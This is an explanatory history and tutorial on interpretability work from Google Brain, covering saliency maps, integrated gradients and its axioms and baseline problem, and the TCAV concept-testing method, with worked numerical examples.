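# Google Brain's concept-based interpretability research and its move into Google DeepMind

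## Google Brain and the problem of explaining neural networks

Google Brain was a deep learning research team at Google that ran from 2011 until April 2023, when Google merged it with its London laboratory, DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google started the team with Andrew Ng, a visiting professor from Stanford. Deep learning is the training of neural networks, which are programs whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure tunes on examples. In 2012 the team trained a neural network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognize cats although nobody had trained it to identify them. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, the team's software for building neural networks, for anyone to use.

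People don't write a neural network's rules, so they can't look them up. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a trained network produces the outputs it does. Researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in the company took it up from about 2015, partly out of a practical concern. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) pointed out that engineers show a network many examples and then hope that it extracts what matters. For a fork, it should learn that there is a handle and two to four tines, and that color and size don't matter. Engineers need a way to check that a network has learned this and not some accident of the training photos. When the three generated images of what one of their own networks associated with the label "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached. They suggested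 that perhaps the training photos had never included a dumbbell without one.

### From pixels to a label

GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, assigns each photo one of about a thousand labels, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran many of the experiments in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* on GoogLeNet and used the zebra as their recurring example.

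GoogLeNet receives a photo as a list of numbers. Its input images are 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photo of a zebra becomes 150,528 numbers. Researchers call each element of a model's input an input feature.

The network then passes this list through a stack of layers (10 to 30 in a typical network of 2015, according to Mordvintsev and colleagues). Each layer is one stage of the computation and consists of many units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative total with zero, and outputs a single number, its activation for this photo. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In GoogLeNet the units sit in a grid laid over the image,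 with many channels at each position. One middle layer has a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels, which gives a vector of 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations. Kim and colleagues write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$.

Engineers used to design the early stages of such systems by hand. In networks like GoogLeNet, training determines what each layer does, as Miller explains in *DeepDream*, an excerpt from his book on art and machines. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the first layer usually responds to edges and corners, the middle layers to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to entire buildings or trees.

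The final layer has one unit per label, and its raw outputs are the logits. The higher the zebra logit, the more the network's computation favors "zebra". A fixed formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

Here $h_k$ is the logit for label $k$. Suppose there were only three labels, with logits of 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 1 for tiger. The probabilities would be about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a change to the photo then raised the horse logit to 5, the zebra probability would drop to just under 50%, even though the zebra logit had not changed. This is a good reason to explain the logit instead of the probability, as Kim and colleagues do.

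One more piece of machinery matters for almost everything that Google's researchers tried. The gradient measures how fast an output changes when one nudges a number that feeds into it. Training depends on it: the procedure computes how the network's error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. To explain a network after training, researchers hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the photo or the activations. For the pixel at position $(a,b)$, the quantity is

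$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

which is the rate at which the logit for label $k$ rises as that pixel's value goes up. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate the idea with a model that has only two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is simply the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. With weights of 3 and −1, say, raising the first input by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, and raising the second by 0.1 takes 0.1 away.

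In that toy model the gradient is the same for every input, so it describes the model completely. In a deep network the gradient describes the network only near one photo, and a second photo of a zebra has a different gradient. The simplest kind of saliency map is a heat map of the zebra logit's gradient over the pixels.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

Anyone with a copy of GoogLeNet can print every activation and gradient for a given image of a zebra, but these numbers are not expressed in terms that people use.

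A stripe spans many pixels, and a pixel that lies on a zebra's flank in one photo may lie on grass in the next. The gradient at that pixel may therefore help explain one picture, but it does not carry over to zebras in general. Kim and colleagues describe this problem mathematically. They treat the state of a model as a vector space $E_m$, whose basis vectors correspond to things like input features and activations. People work in a different space, $E_h$, whose basis vectors correspond to concepts that people understand. An interpretation is then a function $g: E_m \to E_h$ that translates from the first space to the second. When $g$ is linear, Kim and colleagues call this linear interpretability. The translation may fail for some of what is in the model, and it will never cover every concept a person might have. This is more a way of framing the problem than a theory, since nobody can write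 down the basis vectors of $E_h$, which Kim and colleagues call an unknown set.

Single activations looked more promising than pixels, since each one already sums up a good deal of the image. One unit might stand for stripes and another for hooves. Neuroscience has a similar idea, the neuron doctrine, which treats the individual nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single units are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, and that neuroscientists have found the same in brains. A unit that is highly active on the zebra photo may therefore also be highly active on photos of something quite different, so its activation alone does not show what it detected. A concept may also have no unit of its own and exist only as a pattern across many.

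Reading many units together gets further. The usual tool for this is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced in Montreal. To probe a layer of GoogLeNet for stripes, a researcher collects photos of striped things and photos of other things, runs all of them through the network and records the layer's activations each time. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on those recordings, looking for a vector $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

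$$v \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0$$

when the photo shows stripes and not otherwise. GoogLeNet itself stays as it was. If the probe also sorts new photos correctly, then the layer's activations contain information about stripes, in a form that one weighted sum can read out.

Alain and Bengio probed for the labels a network was learning to predict, and found that the labels became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next. They considered this an indirect consequence of training, which requires linear separation only at the last layer. Kim and colleagues probed for concepts that were not among the network's labels. They could easily detect color at every depth, while accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose in the higher layers.

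Even when a probe finds information about stripes in a layer, that information may play no part in the network's decision to answer "zebra". Sharkey and colleagues still list this among the field's open problems, because probes detect correlations in the activations that may or may not drive the output.

### Who worked on explanation at Google

Been Kim, whose work features in most of this history, earned her doctorate at MIT and spent two years at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, before joining Google Brain in 2017. The dates come from DeepAI's unsigned profile *Been Kim*, and a speaker biography from the conference organizer MLconf lists her jobs in the same order. In May 2022, when she appeared on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022), she was a staff research scientist at Brain.

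Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg came from data visualization. They had left IBM Research and set up a studio in Viégas's living room when Google hired them in 2010. In *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, Viégas told Reeve that they had worked with many teams before joining Brain "about two and a half years ago". She also said her team had just released TensorFlow.js, which dates the interview to 2018 and the move to around the start of 2016. At Brain they ran a visualization team. The projects on Google's *Big Picture Group* page include TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that visitors can train in a web browser, and SmoothGrad, a technique for making saliency maps less noisy.

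Viégas and Wattenberg also founded People + AI Research (PAIR) with Jess Holbrook, a user experience researcher, according to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*. Stanford HAI's biography *Fernanda Viégas* places PAIR within Google Brain, but Viégas described it to Reeve as an initiative across Google. Her description is probably more reliable because she co-led PAIR. She and Wattenberg later became professors at Harvard while still working at Google.

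Julius Adebayo's connection to Google Brain was shorter. He is the first author of the paper on sanity checks, which he wrote with Kim and others. The paper has a Google Brain affiliation, but his own address on it is at MIT, and a footnote credits the work to the Google AI Residency Program, a training program for new researchers.

Chris Olah started as an intern and signed the June 2015 *Inceptionism* post with that title. Fortune (2026) reported that he spent three years at Google Brain starting in 2015 and rose to research scientist. According to his home page, *Christopher Olah*, he later led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

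Alexander Mordvintsev, who was first author on the same post, was not at Brain when he wrote the code behind it. According to Google Arts & Culture, he had joined Google's Zurich office in 2014. Miller recounts that he was assigned to the team for SafeSearch, the filter that keeps pornography and spam out of search results. His official duties did not involve neural networks, but Google let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects, and he used that time to explore what happens in a network's middle layers. DeepDream, his technique for exaggerating whatever a layer responds to in an image, therefore came from outside Brain, though Olah helped to present it.

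It is less clear whether integrated gradients, a method for dividing the credit for a prediction among the pixels, came from Google Brain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave their affiliation only as Google Inc. in Mountain View. Taly had become head of data science at the company Fiddler by September 2019, when his speaker biography for a conference (O'Reilly, *Ankur Taly*) listed his previous job as staff research scientist at Google Brain and integrated gradients as his best-known work there. He may have moved to Brain after the paper, or the paper may have omitted the team's name. The evidence supports describing the method only as Google work close to Brain.

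### Four views of what an explanation is

The zebra photo illustrates how these researchers differed in what they wanted from an explanation.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer "zebra", compared with a neutral baseline such as a black image. Techniques like this, which score each input feature's contribution to a single prediction, are called feature attribution methods.

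TCAV, a method developed by Kim and colleagues, tests whether a neural network's predictions depend on human concepts. For example, a user who suspects that a network relies on stripes to recognize zebras supplies photos of striped things, and TCAV measures how sensitive the zebra logit is to that concept across a set of zebra photos.

Mordvintsev and Olah pick a unit or layer of the network, generate an image that activates it strongly, and look at what appears, without choosing a concept such as stripes beforehand. Olah carried this approach into *Distill*, a journal he co-founded, and describes his work as reverse engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which looks for the roles of given components, from the concept-based approach, which starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it.

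Kim came to treat explanation as communication, in which people and machines need a shared language because their concepts differ. In her keynote at ICLR 2022, a large machine learning conference, she argued for developing such a language. In *Been Kim*, a short essay looking ahead to 2023, she called the machines "our aliens" and hoped for a dialogue with them.

The four approaches shared people and software, and were not the work of rival camps. In the TCAV paper, Kim and her colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, thank Mordvintsev, Olah and Ludwig Schubert, who wrote about feature visualization together, for the DeepDream code they used to check that their concept vectors looked like the intended concepts. They also thank Olah for sharing early work on attribution to meaningful channels inside a network. In the same paper they criticize saliency maps, and one of the two kinds they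 showed to human judges was SmoothGrad, from Viégas and Wattenberg's own group. The borrowing continued after this criticism, and the abstracts on Google's *Been Kim* page include a later method that combines integrated gradients with TCAV.

The dumbbell example also shows one approach building on another. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed arms in generated pictures of dumbbells, which was suggestive but didn't measure how much arms mattered to the network. Kim and colleagues returned to the question with TCAV, using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell label than the other concepts they tested. The picture sets were small and the ranking covers only the concepts they chose, but TCAV gave a numerical measure of the effect.

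## Explaining a prediction by crediting the input: integrated gradients

For the zebra photo, a feature attribution consists of 150,528 scores, which people usually view as a heat map. The approach works on a trained network without changing it, and nobody has to guess beforehand which concepts matter. It also concerns individual decisions. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a network may want to know which part of the patient's scan led to it, and Sundararajan and colleagues gave that as one reason for working on the problem.

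### The simpler saliency methods

Researchers had several ways of scoring pixels by 2017. In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is the output to explain, such as the zebra logit, and $x_i$ is one input feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The plain gradient scores a feature by $\partial F(x)/\partial x_i$.
- Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the feature's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial F(x)/\partial x_i$.
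- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the photo, each with different random noise $\epsilon_j$ added: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \partial F(x+\epsilon_j)/\partial x_i$.
- Guided backpropagation works backward through the layers as an ordinary gradient computation does, but at each ReLU it lets the signal through only if the unit's total and the backward signal are both positive.
- Grad-CAM uses the last layer whose units still sit in a grid over the image. If $A_k$ is the grid of activations in channel $k$, and $\omega_k$ is the average gradient of $F$ over that grid, the heat map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \omega_k A_k)$. It is only as fine as the grid.

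Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, review these methods and many variants. They point out that guided backpropagation cannot identify features that count against an answer, because it discards negative signals.

Gradient times input makes the most sense for a linear model. For $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the products are 6 and −1. They add up to the output, 5, so each is a fair measure of what its feature contributed. In a deep network, which is not linear, the products can be badly wrong.

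### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The output rises from $f(0) = 0$ at the baseline to $f(2) = 1$ at the input, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad also gives 0 unless the noise is large enough to reach below 1.

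Large networks behave in a similar way, which researchers call saturation. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fed Inception V4, an image classifier, versions of a photo that went gradually from black to full brightness. The output for the correct label rose early, then barely changed as the image approached the full photo. When a network classifies a photo as a zebra with high confidence, the gradients on the stripes may therefore be tiny, even if the stripes led to that prediction.

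Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Write $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, a photo fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along this line, and the factor in front is how much that feature changes from baseline to input.

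In the example, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 while $2\alpha$ is below 1, which is the first half of the journey, and 0 in the second half. The average is therefore ½, and

$$\mathrm{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 = f(2) - f(0)$$

The input gets credit for the whole change in the output.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at this formula by starting from axioms, conditions they thought any attribution method should meet, because they had come to distrust experimental tests of such methods. One such test is to blank out the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the output drops, but the output may drop only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to check whether the scores fall inside a box that a person drew around the object, but networks can also use the surroundings. In one of their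 examples, the scores for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. They found they could not separate faults of the attribution method from faults of the network or of the altered data.

These are the conditions that matter most:

- Sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A companion condition gives a score of zero to any feature on which the output does not depend at all.
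- Implementation invariance. Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input must get the same scores, however different they are inside.
- Completeness. The scores must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.
- Linearity. If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

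The plain gradient breaks sensitivity, as the example with the flat function shows. Guided backpropagation breaks it as well. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

When $x_1$ is 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 steadily lowers the output from 2 to 0. Guided backpropagation still gives $x_2$ a score of zero because the backward signal that reaches it is negative.

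In the same function, replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ never changes the final output, but it does change the scores from DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass credit backward layer by layer. Both methods therefore violate implementation invariance. Integrated gradients depends only on the gradients of the overall function, so its scores stay the same. For inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zeros, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 in both versions, which add up to the output of 1.

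Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of all the scores. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ makes every other score zero, so that feature receives the entire difference. Integrated gradients therefore satisfies sensitivity too.

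I think completeness is the most useful of the four in practice, since it gives the scores a unit.

Integrated gradients, unlike a plain gradient map, can show what share of a prediction score comes from each part of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

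### Computing the scores, and what they turned up

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software averages the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced steps instead. If $g_i(\alpha)$ stands for the gradient for feature $i$ at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, the approximation is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{g_i(1/m) + g_i(2/m) + \dots + g_i(1)}{m}$$

For a photo, this means making $m$ pictures of increasing brightness, computing the gradient for each, averaging the gradients, and multiplying the average by the photo's difference from the baseline. In the one-input example with five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96. With one step, the only point is the input itself, and with a baseline of zero the formula becomes gradient times input, which gives 0.

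Completeness lets developers check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues advised adding up the scores, comparing the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and using more steps if the two disagree. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

The applications are the best argument that people can learn something new from the scores. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for relied on "how many" to predict a number, as expected, but it also treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a second chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbors. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about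 pairs of atoms. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the scores clustered on what seemed to be lesions in the retina, positive around the edges and negative inside.

The method's inventors chose these cases, so the cases show that it can expose a fault, but not how often it does. A heat map can also look persuasive without depending on what the network learned, which is why Adebayo and colleagues later tested such maps on networks with randomized weights.

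### In what sense the method is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice among all methods that meet their axioms. A black image can be changed into a photo by many routes, for instance by adding the red values before the green and blue ones. They called methods that add up gradients along such a route path methods. Citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project, they claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the condition on irrelevant features.

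They added a symmetry requirement to single out the straight line. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, both must get the same score. According to their theorem, only the straight line guarantees this.

The claim about path methods was false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the error to the borrowed theorem. Friedman assumed that a project never gets cheaper when someone demands more of it, and that nobody's share of the cost is negative, but a network's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Without Friedman's assumptions, a route that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, and it can give negative credit to a feature that only ever increases the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an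 axiom that forbids such negative credit. The repaired version covers averages over many routes as well as single routes.

The symmetry theorem had a gap too. Symmetry constrains only features that start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a curved route can satisfy it by keeping such features equal along the way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed the gap by also requiring that scores not depend on units, so that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change them. With that requirement, the straight line is again the only choice among single routes on which no feature reverses direction.

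So integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a particular list of axioms for a given baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who proved several such results, still think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and they expect that properties suited to other settings would rule out integrated gradients. Later researchers proved impossibility theorems about whether meeting axioms makes a score useful.

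### The link to Shapley values

The main alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Applied to a network, the method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and measures how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order of switching. Integrated gradients corresponds to the related Aumann-Shapley method, which economists devised for sharing costs when people can demand any amount instead of only taking part or staying out.

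Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and inputs of 1 and 3. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, so only $x_1$ affects the output and integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1. The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

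Their stronger objection to Shapley values was the amount of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000 factorial possible orders. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. They also worried that Shapley values depend on images that are part photo and part baseline, which look nothing like the training data. This objection is weaker because integrated gradients uses half-faded photos, which are not normal training images either, as Sturmfels and colleagues noted.

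### The baseline problem

The most serious objection is that the scores depend on the baseline, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. Because each score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even in a picture of a blackbird. Sturmfels and colleagues found that maps for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. They also imagined a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero would get no credit, although it would be fatal.

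Sundararajan and colleagues argued that any attribution needs a baseline, because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. They advised choosing a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. They conceded that random noise fits this description as well as a black image does, but preferred black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. Black pixels score zero against a black baseline because nothing about them has changed. This is consistent with their view, but most people would want to know whether a blackbird's black feathers contributed to the prediction.

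Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the photo, random noise, and the image as far as possible from the original. They also tried expected gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines taken from the training data. This avoids overlooking any one color, but the scores need more computation to converge. On 1,000 images, training-data and uniform-noise baselines did well when the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such tests favor baselines that resemble the removal method. They declined to name a best baseline.

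The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photos, using a measure on which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline (the usual default), 0.272 with an average color and 0.304 with a blurred photo. The paper promotes its own method, which varies less with the baseline, and the measure may have the same bias as the tests of Sturmfels and colleagues.

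*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the possibility that no baseline suits every input while staying close to real data, which would make the need for a baseline a fundamental flaw. Wang and colleagues describe a variant without an explicit baseline, which follows the photo as it goes from completely blurred to sharp. But a completely blurred photo is a uniform average color, so this variant still has a starting point, though the user doesn't choose it.

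The best reply is that the baseline defines the question that the explanation answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage for this reason, but warns against baselines that could never occur in nature, such as an average state that the system never reaches. The reply seems right when there is an obvious comparison. For example, a doctor might reasonably ask why a patient's risk is higher than a typical healthy person's, which makes the typical person the baseline. A photo of a zebra has no such obvious comparison, and a reader who sees only the heat map will not know that the photo is being compared with a black image.

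### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Integrated gradients is still used on language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The method scores each number in the embedding, and adding up these scores gives one score for the token.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find which words in a prompt lead a model to classify the text as a test rather than real use. The researchers had two Phi-3 models answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment", then attributed the difference between the logits for the two answers to the input, using 50 steps from the baseline. They set the gradients for their own instructions to zero so that only the text under study received credit. *GrAInS* (2025) finds influential tokens in order to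 steer a model, meaning to change its behavior while it runs without retraining it. Integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods the researchers tried, which included plain gradients and SmoothGrad, both for language models and for models that also take images.

The formula works equally well on units inside a network. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to choose which units to remove. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), a paper on social bias, cautions that a single unit in the lower layers of a deep language model tends to contribute very little to the final output, which makes it harder to trace bias to individual units. People who try to reverse-engineer networks from their internal parts often use a technique called attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies it as gradient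 times input under a new name, which makes it integrated gradients with a single step.

The baseline problem is worse for text than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros. They knew that no real word has that embedding, but reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero represents complete unimportance. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that this baseline makes integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models. Inputs near zero are unlike anything the model saw in training, and the large gradients there dominate the total. In the paper's example, tokens early in the text got far too much credit, which obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. This is one example from researchers with a competing method, and it doesn't contradict the result in *GrAInS*, since scores can be good enough for steering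 and still be wrong about particular words.

One response is to build a model that has a sensible baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to fill in hidden words, each replaced by a special mask symbol. The model learns during training to treat this symbol as a position with no information, so the researchers use it as the baseline. They consider this choice more important than the attribution algorithm itself. They also point out that training a model only to predict the next word provides no comparable baseline.

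## Explaining a model in human concepts: TCAV

Been Kim and her colleagues at Google developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to answer questions such as whether stripes matter to a network's label "zebra" in general. A person with heat maps of fifty zebras would still have to judge this by eye. TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1 for how often a concept pushes the network toward a given label. The team released the method in 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018.

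On their code page, Kim and colleagues argue that people think and communicate with concepts, and that a list of weights gets harder to understand as it grows. An explanation in terms of color, texture or gender should be clear to anyone who knows those words, even without training in machine learning. They also wanted a method that works on a finished network without retraining it and that covers a whole class, meaning all the inputs with one label.

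Integrated gradients produces scores that together account for a single prediction in full. With TCAV, two concepts can both score 0.9 for the same label, because the scores aren't shares of a total.

### From example photos to a direction

To test the concept of stripes, the user supplies photos of striped things and a set of random photos. Software then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart at a chosen layer $l$. The sets can be small, as in the dumbbell test.

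This classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the layer's activation space, with striped photos mostly on one side and random photos mostly on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to that surface and points toward the striped side. Moving a photo's activations along the CAV raises the classifier's score for stripes.

The classifier may have picked up on something other than stripes that the example photos share. As one check, Kim and colleagues sorted other pictures by how closely their activations matched a CAV and looked at the extremes. For example, they sorted pictures of corgis by similarity to "porous" and pictures of chief executives by similarity to "suit".

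Related concepts, such as striped, dotted and meshed textures, tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions. To separate them, a relative CAV replaces the random comparison set with related concepts. For example, the classifier can be trained on striped photos against a mix of dotted and meshed ones, so that it learns what distinguishes stripes from other textures. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the classifier and therefore its vector, so if brown hair against black hair scores 0.9 for some label, black against brown scores 0.1.

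### From a direction to a score

Since a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, TCAV adds a step that involves the output. Let $h_{l,k}$ stand for the rest of the network after layer $l$, which takes that layer's activations and produces the logit for label $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of input $x$ is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV $v_C$ for concept $C$:

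$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

This is a directional derivative. Software computes the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which the result is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in class } k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in class } k}$$

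In a hypothetical example, a layer has two units and the zebra class has four photos. The CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8) in one run and (0.8, 0.6) in a second run with different random photos.

| Photo | Gradient of the zebra logit | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
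| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

For photo B and the first CAV, the derivative is −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. In the second run, photo B's derivative becomes negative and the score drops to 0.5, which is what a direction with no consistent effect would get.

The score doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives. If photo D's derivative were 40 instead of 0.4, the score would still be 0.75. A score near 1 therefore means that the concept helps the zebra prediction for almost every zebra photo, but it doesn't show by how much.

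If only weighted sums separate a late layer from the logits, the gradient is the same for every photo, as in the earlier two-input toy model. Every derivative for a given CAV then has the same sign, so the score must be exactly 0 or 1, however weak the concept's influence.

The saturation problem that integrated gradients addresses also affects TCAV, because TCAV takes a plain gradient at the photo's own activations. If the logit has leveled off in the direction of stripes, the derivative is 0, and the photo counts against the concept.

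### Telling a concept from noise

Any set of photos yields a CAV, and any CAV yields a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each time with the same concept photos and a fresh set of random ones. They then use a two-sided t-test, a standard statistical check, of whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

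Here $\bar{T}$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of runs. If the test can't rule out 0.5, they discard the concept. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers test several hypotheses at once. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, which makes little sense. The test removed it, and "striped" was the most important concept in every CAV that survived in that layer.

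With many runs, even a score close to 0.5 can pass the test. Ten runs that average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a $t$ of about 7.9. With the same spread, 500 runs that average 0.52 give about 4.5, which also passes easily. But a concept that helps the zebra prediction on only 52% of zebra images explains very little, so it makes sense to read the score and the test together.

In practice people use far fewer runs. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, recommends at least ten random sets. The usage example on the code page uses two, presumably for speed. The test Li describes also differs from the original. It compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are made with a random set of photos in place of the concept's photos. This seems safer than comparing them with 0.5, especially in late layers, where a meaningless direction can score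 1. In Li's example, which used the classifier Inception V3 and ten random sets of 50 images, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for the zebra class and "dotted" failed.

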